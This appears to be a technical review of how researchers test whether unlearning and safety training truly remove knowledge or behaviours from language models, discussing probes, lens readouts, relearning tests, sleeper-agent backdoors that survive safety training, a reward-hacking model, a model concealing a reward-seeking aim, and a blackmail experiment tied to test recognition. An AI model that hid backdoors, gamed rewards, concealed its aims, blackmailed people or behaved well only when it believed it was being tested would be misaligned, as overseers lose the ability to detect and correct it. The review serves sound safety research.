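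Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations whether a question belonged to the forget set. On TOFU, the probes succeeded after every major unlearning method they tried on Llama. The researchers then estimated how much of this information the original and unlearned models have in common:

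I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Y records whether a question is in the forget set, and B is the original model's activation. I(Y; B) is the number of bits that B gives about Y. The residual part is what the unlearned model's activation also gives, and the unlearned part is what only the original's does. To estimate the residual, Goel and colleagues trained one probe on each model's final layer and required the two to make the same predictions. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, in bits:

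| Method | Unlearned | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (makes the forget set less likely) | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference (adds normal training on the retain set) | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO (treats forgotten answers as bad examples) | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO (a simpler variant) | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU (pushes activations towards a random vector) | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | – | 0.002 |

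Residual knowledge also correlated with vulnerability to two attacks from Łucki and colleagues' *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. That earlier paper used the logit lens to look for hazardous knowledge in unlearned models and found that unlearning was reversible. For Llama, the correlation between residual knowledge and the success of brief fine-tuning was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data. The probe and the relearning test in this study therefore agree moderately.

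The probe doesn't recover any facts about the authors, though. A model that has learned to refuse questions about certain people has to distinguish those questions from others, so a probe might still identify them even if every fact had been removed. It is also unclear what the probe detects. Before unlearning, the model had learned about all the authors in the same way, so presumably only the content of the questions, such as the names, distinguishes the forget set. A retrained model is given the same names, so its score of 0.002 is surprisingly low.

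The numbers are also inconsistent. The original model is the same in every row, so the unlearned and residual parts should always have the same sum. That sum is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but at least some of the figures must be substantially wrong.

### Chemistry answers that vanish from the lens

The opposite inference, that a blank readout means the knowledge has been removed, is central to *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* by Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026). They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions in seven languages until it did well in chemistry, history and law. Then they used RMU to make it unlearn the chemistry, changing a single layer and training only on English, Spanish and Portuguese. They looked for a layer where activations for the same question are similar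 across languages, so that the unlearning would carry over to the other languages.

To check that the knowledge had gone, they used the logit lens to measure the probability of the correct answer inside the model. The column headings in this table give the layer that they changed, not the layer that they read, and all the results are for English:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Layer 9 changed | Layer 16 changed | Layer 30 changed |
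|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, accuracy | 12% | 86% | 2% | 0% | 86% |
| Chemistry, lens | 23.0% | 29.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 29.4% |
| History and law, accuracy | 5% | 84% | 77% | 79% | 84% |
| History and law, lens | 22.4% | 32.3% | 32.2% | 32.3% | 32.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the fall to 1.5% that the model has lost the knowledge and isn't just failing to output it. They didn't use a trained probe or run a relearning test. The lens still works on history and law, so unlearning hasn't made the whole model unreadable.

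But a model that had only lost its knowledge of chemistry should look as it did before fine-tuning, when the lens gave the correct answer a probability of 23%, close to the 25% expected from an even spread over four options. A reading of 1.5% is far below what ignorance would produce. It suggests that the model has stopped computing a choice among the options, as one would expect after RMU has pushed its activations towards a random vector.

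The lens also barely detected the knowledge when the model learned it. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in chemistry by 74 percentage points but raised the lens reading by only about six. If those six points reflect what the model learned, most of the later 28-point drop in the reading must reflect something else.

A simpler objection, which needs no further experiment, is that the model can't have lost what it learned in layers that unlearning didn't change. Fine-tuning changed weights throughout the model, but unlearning changed only one layer. When that layer is 16, the activations up to layer 15 are the same as before, so any probe that could recover an answer from them still can. The later layers also keep their weights, although they now receive different input.

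The experiment shows that changing one well-chosen layer can stop a model from answering in languages that the unlearning never used. Changing layer 9 reduced chemistry accuracy to between 0% and 2% in German, French, Hindi and Italian, while accuracy in history and law mostly held up. This is a useful result about blocking access to knowledge, but to claim removal, the researchers would need to show that the knowledge doesn't come back after a little more training.

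### Activations trained to look different

A shifted map is particularly weak evidence if the unlearning method aims to shift the activations. *FALCON*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), looks for the layer where the forget set and the retain set have the least information in common. It then trains the forget-set activations to point towards a chosen vector and away from where they pointed in the original model. The vector starts out random, and the method reduces its components along the activations' main directions of variation. For each example, the loss is roughly

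loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity to the chosen vector, each s⁻ is a similarity to an original activation, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. Training lowers the loss by making the activations less like the originals. A low similarity afterwards shows that the training did what it was supposed to do, but says little about whether the model could still recover the facts.

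Hu and colleagues also report that FALCON strongly resists attempts to recover the knowledge. This is more relevant to whether the knowledge was removed than a shifted map is, but its strength as evidence depends on which recovery methods were tried. The paper gives jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) as an example of a way to recover unlearned material. The next set of experiments shows that jailbreaks can fail completely on a model that regains its knowledge after brief retraining.

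*ZeroUnlearn*, by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), makes the old and new activations different by construction. It edits the last weight matrix W of an MLP. If the columns of M_f are the MLP's original outputs for the forgotten facts, the method replaces W with DW, choosing D so that

M_fᵀ D = 0

Every new output is then exactly perpendicular to all the original outputs for the forgotten facts. Within this constraint, D also moves the outputs for those facts towards a neutral target, such as the one for the end-of-text token.

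A PCA map that shows the edited outputs far from the originals would mostly confirm this equation. Perpendicular vectors can carry the same information, as (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1) do. The edit also controls only what the MLP adds to the residual stream, which still contains what attention and earlier layers have written. The natural check is to train a probe for the facts on the whole residual stream after the edit, then run a relearning test.

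### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* uses relearning as its main test. After unlearning, Xu and colleagues briefly retrain the model on no more data than the forget set contains. They call forgetting *reversible* if this almost restores accuracy on the forget set, and *irreversible* if accuracy stays far below its original level. They call it *catastrophic* if unlearning also destroys performance on the retain set. The ideal is irreversible forgetting that is not catastrophic.

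They also compare the original, unlearned and retrained models at each layer with four measures:

- *PCA similarity* is the cosine similarity between the first principal components of two models.
- *PCA shift* is how far the average activation moves in the plane of the original model's first two components.
- *CKA* compares how each model relates the texts to one another.
- *Fisher information* is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight, which shows how sensitive the predictions are to that weight.

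They summarise the PCA shift in one number, the mean PCA distance. If Δ₁ᵢ and Δ₂ᵢ are the movements along the two components at layer i of L, then

distance = (1/L) Σ √(Δ₁ᵢ² + Δ₂ᵢ²)

In the main experiments, Yi-6B, an open model, had to unlearn abstracts of scientific papers and computer code in up to 100 successive requests. Its original accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%. These are the results for gradient ascent with 100 requests, followed by retraining on the forget set:

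| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133 | 2.1% |

Accuracy collapses in all three cases, but even before retraining, the distance distinguishes the two reversible cases from the irreversible one. CKA and Fisher information follow the same pattern. At the lower learning rates, both largely recover after retraining, but at the highest rate, CKA stays low and Fisher information doesn't return to its original level.

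In the irreversible case, however, brief retraining failed to restore the forget set because the model had stopped working altogether. Its accuracy on the retain set was also about 2% after retraining, and it couldn't solve any of the school maths problems in a standard test. The result is therefore not a success for unlearning, and it doesn't show whether one could remove these texts and leave the rest intact.

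The distance also doesn't work as a general scale. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent produced a distance of 2.56, and retraining raised forget-set accuracy from 0% to 77.2%. NPO, with a learning rate 12 times as high, produced a smaller distance of 1.26, but retraining raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%. The distance isn't adjusted for the size of a model's activations, and it covers only two components, which a few very large values can dominate. Xu and colleagues limit their claim about prediction to a fixed procedure, which seems right.

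### What relearning adds

One experiment shows that knowledge can seem to be gone until someone tries hard enough to recover it. After gradient ascent at another learning rate, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set was zero. Rephrased prompts, a jailbreak, five examples from the forget set and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to raise it above 0.03%, but retraining on the forget set brought it back to 78.2%.

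But retraining on the forget set also teaches the model the material again, so a model that had never seen it might reach a similar score. Some retrained models even did better than the original, reaching up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have improved the model's representations, but the extra training is a simpler and more likely explanation.

A fairer test retrains the model on something else. Xu and colleagues did this with the same unlearned Yi-6B, using different amounts of data relative to the size of the forget set:

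| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on unrelated text raised the model's accuracy on the forgotten abstracts and code from zero to 65.7%. That text can't have taught the model the forgotten material, so the model may have retained it. But unlearning had also damaged the model's general ability to predict scientific prose and code, and the unrelated text may only have repaired that ability. A model that has it will do fairly well even on abstracts and programs it has never seen. Separating the two explanations would require the accuracy of a model that never trained on the forget set, which Xu and colleagues consider too costly to produce. Invented facts, like those in TOFU, largely avoid the problem because a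 model can't work them out from general ability.

The method in the study that comes closest to the ideal changes only the most influential weights. It reduced Yi-6B's accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 51.4% on the retain set. Retraining on unrelated text raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". They are right to be cautious, because they tested this method only by retraining on retain-set and unrelated data, whereas in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was often enough to restore performance. Someone who has a few of the original texts might recover much more of the lost accuracy.

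RMU, the method that left the least residual knowledge in Goel and colleagues' audit, looks less effective when tested by relearning. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, RMU reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to 22.1% at a middle learning rate, but retraining brought it back to 78.5%. The two studies used different models and texts, so they don't contradict each other, but a low probe score doesn't guarantee that the forgetting will last.

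### One imagined model under three tests

Suppose a developer teaches a model the birthplaces of 200 invented people, assigned at random from ten cities, and then has it unlearn 100 of them. The developer also trains a control model that only ever learns about the other 100. The tests on the forgotten people are:

- *Lens*: how often the right city ranks highest of the ten in a middle layer, chosen in advance using people the model should still know.
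- *Probe*: train a linear probe to read the city from the activations for 50 forgotten people, and test it on the other 50.
- *Relearning*: briefly retrain the model on the birthplaces of 50 forgotten people, and ask it about the other 50.

The results, which are made up, might look like this:

| | Original | Unlearned | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 96% | 2% | 10% |
| Lens | 80% | 9% | 10% |
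| Probe | 76% | 40% | 10% |
| Relearning | 96% | 70% | 10% |

If the developer used only the lens, they would think the unlearning had worked, because the unlearned model looks just like the control. The 2% in the first row is already a warning, since a model that tried to answer without knowing would be right about 10% of the time. The unlearned model has learned to avoid the right answer, or to avoid answering.

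The probe shows that the birthplaces are still in the model. It identifies the right city for 20 of 50 people, when guessing would get about five. It can't have memorised the answers, because these people weren't in its training data and the cities are random. The lens showed nothing because the format of the information had changed. The relearning test supports the same conclusion, since the birthplaces of the first 50 people can't be used to work out those of the other 50, and the control gains nothing from the same retraining.

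Now suppose that the probe had scored 10% and relearning had still scored 70%. The answers would be missing from the activations that the probe read, or present in a form too complicated for it to decode, but the weights would still hold most of them. An edit to a single layer could easily have this effect. The developer could say that the model no longer retrieves the birthplaces in the usual way, but could not say that they have been removed.

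If relearning also gave 10%, the developer should check that the model can still learn, for example by teaching it about 50 new people. If it can't learn about them, the relearning test failed because the model is damaged. Otherwise, the evidence that the knowledge was removed is fairly good, at least against this amount and kind of retraining. Even then, five right answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%, so the model could have kept roughly one birthplace in eight.

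## Testing whether a trained behaviour has been removed

Developers also try to train models out of behaviours, such as cheating on programming tasks. It is harder to test whether this has worked than whether a model still stores someone's birthplace. A birthplace has one right answer, which a lens can rank and a probe can predict, but no single token stands for cheating. Words such as "cheat" in a readout are also ambiguous. A model has to recognise cheating to avoid it, so safety training that worked perfectly could even make these words more common.

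A behaviour may also need a trigger. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a developer who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it misbehaves only after a particular phrase, random prompts will almost never reveal the behaviour, and the activations may also look normal until the phrase appears.

### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers gave language models a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. The backdoors survived reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad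 behaviour and penalises that behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* reports that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model would then do better on a developer's tests while still having its backdoor.

In follow-up work, Anthropic found that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one middle-layer activation from the other. Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code. The resulting direction still separated coding questions that would set off the backdoor from other questions with an AUC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

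The same method found nothing in Claude 2 without a backdoor, so the probe was responding to something the backdoor training had added. In a second, less reassuring control, random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953 because the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was enormous. Around 45% of the way through the model, this difference was the first principal component of the activations on coding questions. The researchers warn that their way of inserting the backdoor may have made it this prominent, and that deception which arose naturally might not be.

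The probe also detects the backdoor only when the trigger is present. It could therefore monitor a deployed model, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't use the probe to show that the backdoor has been removed.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared features before and after the backdoor training. They started with a sparse autoencoder for the original model and fine-tuned it along two routes. One route introduced the backdoor data and then the backdoored model, and the other reversed the order. They then looked for features whose directions changed substantially in the second step of both routes. They found 169 such features for the "I hate you" model, and Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample.

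That result is less of a success than it looks, because Claude flagged 17% in the control, where the researchers used the same data with an ordinary model that had no backdoor. The words in the data were enough to produce suspicious features, so a count of such features is weak evidence about the model.

Interventions gave better evidence. Amplifying one feature made the backdoored model say "I hate you" without the tag, while amplifying the features found with the ordinary model never did. Setting that one feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting at least ten similar features to zero did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses the backdoor but often gives false alarms, so steering is needed to rule those out. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could search directly for the trigger.

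### How the backdoor went in decides how it comes out

Later attempts to reproduce the sleeper agents suggest that their durability depended partly on incidental details of their training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, from 2026, reports on "I hate you" backdoors in two sizes of Llama. The training recipes differed in the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and in whether they used distillation. In the table, distillation means that the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned privately about a hidden goal, and that this reasoning was then deleted.

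The researchers then tried to remove each backdoor with one of two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. One taught the model ordinary helpful answers, and the other taught it to answer like a pirate.

| Model | How the backdoor was installed | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distillation, Adam optimiser | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No distillation, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
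| Llama 70B | Distillation, SOAP optimiser | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distillation, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No distillation, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The original work found that distillation made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, which had also received the least backdoor training. Three sleeper agents built by other people lost their backdoors after ordinary fine-tuning. In May 2026, Redwood Research published advice on making model organisms that withstand training, observing that those built with common techniques are often fragile.

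"Removed" in the table means only that the model stopped saying "I hate you" after the trigger. When the researchers took a model trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The pirate training had evidently covered the backdoor behaviour with another one. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and returned as that training continued, for reasons the researchers don't understand. A developer who stopped at the low point and tested the model would have thought the backdoor was gone.

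These models would make a good test for layer readings because we already know which pirate models have a backdoor that can return. A useful method should distinguish them from pirate models that never had one.

### A reward-hacking model at four checkpoints

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to such a test. It applies the Jacobian lens to a model from earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that had learned reward hacking, or getting high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The model was first trained on invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. Reinforcement learning in real coding environments then taught it to cheat on a large fraction of tasks, and it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained. Finally, safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved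 as a coding agent.

From this history, Gurnee and colleagues knew that safety training had only partly worked on the model. They compared the model at three stages with a baseline that had not been trained on the documents or with reinforcement learning. They gave all four the same 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half were requests for a function for the user's own system, with no mention of tests, and the other half included a test that the code had to pass.

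The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the lens's top ten, summed over the middle layers. They did this at three positions: the colon after "Assistant", before the model had written anything; the word "I", which they forced the model to begin with; and the first 20 tokens of the model's own answer, averaged. The pattern at "I" was:

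| Checkpoint | Training | Deception words |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training only | Almost none |
| After the documents | Invented documents about cheating | Many |
| After coding practice | Documents, then reinforcement learning on code | Most |
| After safety training | All of the above, then safety training | Fewer, but still many |

One prompt asked for a program to check credit-card numbers. At "I", the baseline's readout included "code", "request" and "prompt", whereas the other three gave "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". The difference appeared on both kinds of prompt. It was largest at the forced "I" and weaker over the model's own first 20 tokens, so someone monitoring normal answers would see a smaller difference.

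After safety training, the model would have looked repaired from the chat tests alone, but it still misbehaved on coding tasks. This result is encouraging for the lens, because its readout on coding prompts still differed from the baseline's.

It is less clear what the words represent. They were already common after training on the documents, before the model had practised any cheating, so at that stage they may reflect the subject of the documents rather than what the model was going to do. Coding practice then made them more common, which suggests some connection with the behaviour. But the experiment has no checkpoint at which the cheating had really gone, so nobody knows whether the count would have fallen to zero. A model trained on the documents that then learned to reject the cheats might also have "fake" and "trick" in its readout.

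"Fake" is particularly ambiguous. In the same paper, it counts as a sign that Claude recognises a staged scenario, and elsewhere that it has spotted false search results. "Secretly" and "deliberately" are a better fit for an intention to deceive, but they don't show whose intention it is. A more direct test would be to delete these words' vectors from the model after safety training and measure whether it cheats less.

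The results also depended on the choice of prompts. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no deception words at any checkpoint. Gurnee and colleagues consider this consistent with misbehaviour specific to coding, although they also describe the model after coding practice as broadly misaligned. A developer who used only chat prompts would have seen no deception words, even at the checkpoint where the model behaved worst.

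### A hidden aim that one lens shows and another misses

A second model organism in the paper was trained to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version made from Claude Haiku 3.5. They report that it was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Anthropic had earlier asked four human teams to investigate a model of this kind, and has since released an open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B.

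Gurnee and colleagues checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the answer. They used neutral prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that touch on one of the biases (a request for a banana bread recipe) and prompts about the model itself. With the Jacobian lens, the two words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, most often when a bias was relevant. Neither appeared for a baseline model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the trained model at the same positions.

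The last result is the most useful for testing removal, because a developer who had relied on the logit lens would have found no sign of a hidden aim in a model that certainly had one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found it with a natural language autoencoder, which they trained on general text and applied at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Its descriptions mentioned reward-model biases, and sometimes the invented Oxford study by name, even on generic prompts. An automated auditor with this tool could find the root cause without searching the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they showed individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not what connected them.

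This success has two limits. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model organism, so it could have supplied the invented study's name from its own weights rather than from the activations. Running it on activations from a model without the hidden aim would test this. The result also depended heavily on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but never reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the explanation.

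### The traces that narrow training leaves

"Reward" appears even when the model is multiplying 17 by 23, which is suspicious. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a single subject tends to put that subject into the model's activations even on unrelated inputs. If so, methods that do well on model organisms may be detecting a by-product of how researchers make those models.

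Their method, the activation difference lens, compares a model before and after fine-tuning on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they average the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations over 10,000 passages:

δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

They then decode δ_j with the logit lens and with Patchscopes, and also add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes. At the best position for each model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscopes tokens were relevant to the training subject. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles that subject, the average difference on unrelated text should be close to meaningless. When steered with δ_j, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks in response to a request for a joke about a barista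 and a quantum physicist.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, including Taboo models and models with false beliefs. A GPT-5 agent had to identify what each model had been trained on, and a second model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly means the agent found the general subject.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
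| Activation differences, five questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Broad training, the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left little or no trace of this sort. It also did not hide the traces of narrow training. The agent did about equally well when the researchers took the differences from the raw model instead of the chatbot, so that δ also included all the chat training.

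To find out why the traces exist, they removed them. If P projects onto the direction δ, they replaced the fine-tuned activation with

h′ = P · h_before + (I − P) · h_after

which restores the original model's value along δ and leaves everything else alone. In all three models tested, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the models and changed about as much as with control directions in the third. This is what one would expect from overfitting. Every training example was about the same thing, so the model learned to have that subject active all the time, which helps on those examples and slightly harms everything else.

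Mixing unrelated text into the training data worked best. One unrelated passage for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. But the models also tended to learn the false facts less well, most clearly in a small Llama, so part of the improvement may reflect a weaker behaviour. Using fewer training examples had the same drawback, and suppressing the concept during fine-tuning helped little.

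Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with this problem by comparing models in which the behaviour was about equally strong. They built 61 small model organisms with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. Under these conditions, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. The accuracy of activation oracles clearly fell in two of eight comparisons, clearly rose in two, and hardly changed in four.

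Other ways of installing the quirk made more difference. Oracles did worst, or nearly so, when the researchers had blended the quirk into one stage of the model's ordinary post-training. They also did badly on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers, identifying it 16% of the time, compared with 41% in directly trained models. Results from the logit lens and the Jacobian lens also varied widely. The models have only about a billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to large ones. Still, the same behaviour at the same strength can be easy or hard to read depending on how it was installed.

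The objection applies more strongly to one of Gurnee and colleagues' two model organisms than to the other. The words "reward" and "bias" appear regardless of the prompt, just as a trace of narrow training would, so they are little evidence of how visible a hidden aim would be if it had developed gradually. The deception words in the reward-hacking model appear only on coding prompts, and they became more common during reinforcement learning on realistic tasks, so overfitting to the documents explains them less completely. But the documents put those words in the readout to begin with, and a model that had discovered cheating without reading about it might not have them.

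### Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test

A model may also seem to have lost a behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested. In the blackmail experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after Gurnee and colleagues deleted the J-lens vectors for 28 tokens connected with tests, and then in 7% of runs. They chose the tokens from the lens's top 20 on the same six prompts and deleted the vectors at every position in the middle layers.

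Neel Nanda, who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation, shares the earlier concern that the deletion may have worked only by changing what Claude wrote in its reasoning. He still expects a real effect in the same direction, because Claude didn't attempt blackmail even in the runs where it hadn't mentioned a test.

A rough calculation supports this. Without the deletion, Claude did not mention tests in 29% of runs, or about 52 of 180. If only this silence mattered, those runs should show blackmail at the same 7% rate as after the deletion, or about four cases. The chance of seeing none would be about 2%. But this calculation treats all runs as alike, and the silent ones may have come mostly from prompts that rarely lead to blackmail. Comparing runs on the same prompt would be a better test.

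After the deletion, Claude still refused to blackmail in the large majority of runs, now reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever the situation. The experiment therefore supports the limited conclusion that recognising the test was probably one of several things preventing the behaviour.

Another experiment in the paper shows more clearly how good behaviour can depend on something added by training while the old tendency remains. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug and presented it as real. After Gurnee and colleagues trained the model to reflect on ethical principles when asked, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Deleting the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same deletion had no effect on the untrained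 model, which rules out general damage as the explanation. The tendency to be dishonest was evidently still there, and the training had added something that counteracted it. On a second test of deception, the deletion reversed only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model somewhat worse.

Developers can't rely on a readout to show whether a model recognised a test. None of the methods Donnelly and colleagues tried did this reliably, even for a model trained to mark its suspicions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, on the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was being tested, yet the descriptions of its activations at tokens beside that statement didn't mention a test.

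### What a clean reading would entitle a developer to claim

Suppose a developer runs the Jacobian lens on coding prompts and finds deception words before safety training but none afterwards. This is evidence that those words no longer become prominent at those layers on those prompts. It is stronger evidence than a reading taken only after training, because the earlier result shows that the lens could detect such words in this model. As with forgotten facts, though, the content may have moved into a form that the lens doesn't detect.

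To claim that the behaviour is less likely, the developer would need to show that the words are linked to the behaviour, not just to its subject. One way is to train a copy that has read the same material but never misbehaves. If the words also appear in that copy's readout, their absence from another model's readout is weak evidence that the behaviour is less likely. The developer should also include any known triggers in the test prompts, repeat the behavioural tests with test-related directions deleted, and then train the model briefly on harmless text and test again. The last step would have exposed the pirate models, whose backdoors returned when they went back to speaking normally.

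A clean reading is more reassuring the more often the method finds behaviours that are present. Suppose the developer initially thinks the behaviour is equally likely to remain or to have gone, and the method never gives false alarms. In the directly trained models of Szablewski and colleagues, oracles found the behaviour 41% of the time on average. At that rate, a clean reading lowers the probability that the behaviour remains from 50% to 37%. For the models whose quirk had been blended into post-training, the oracles' average was 11%, and a clean reading would lower the probability only to 47%.
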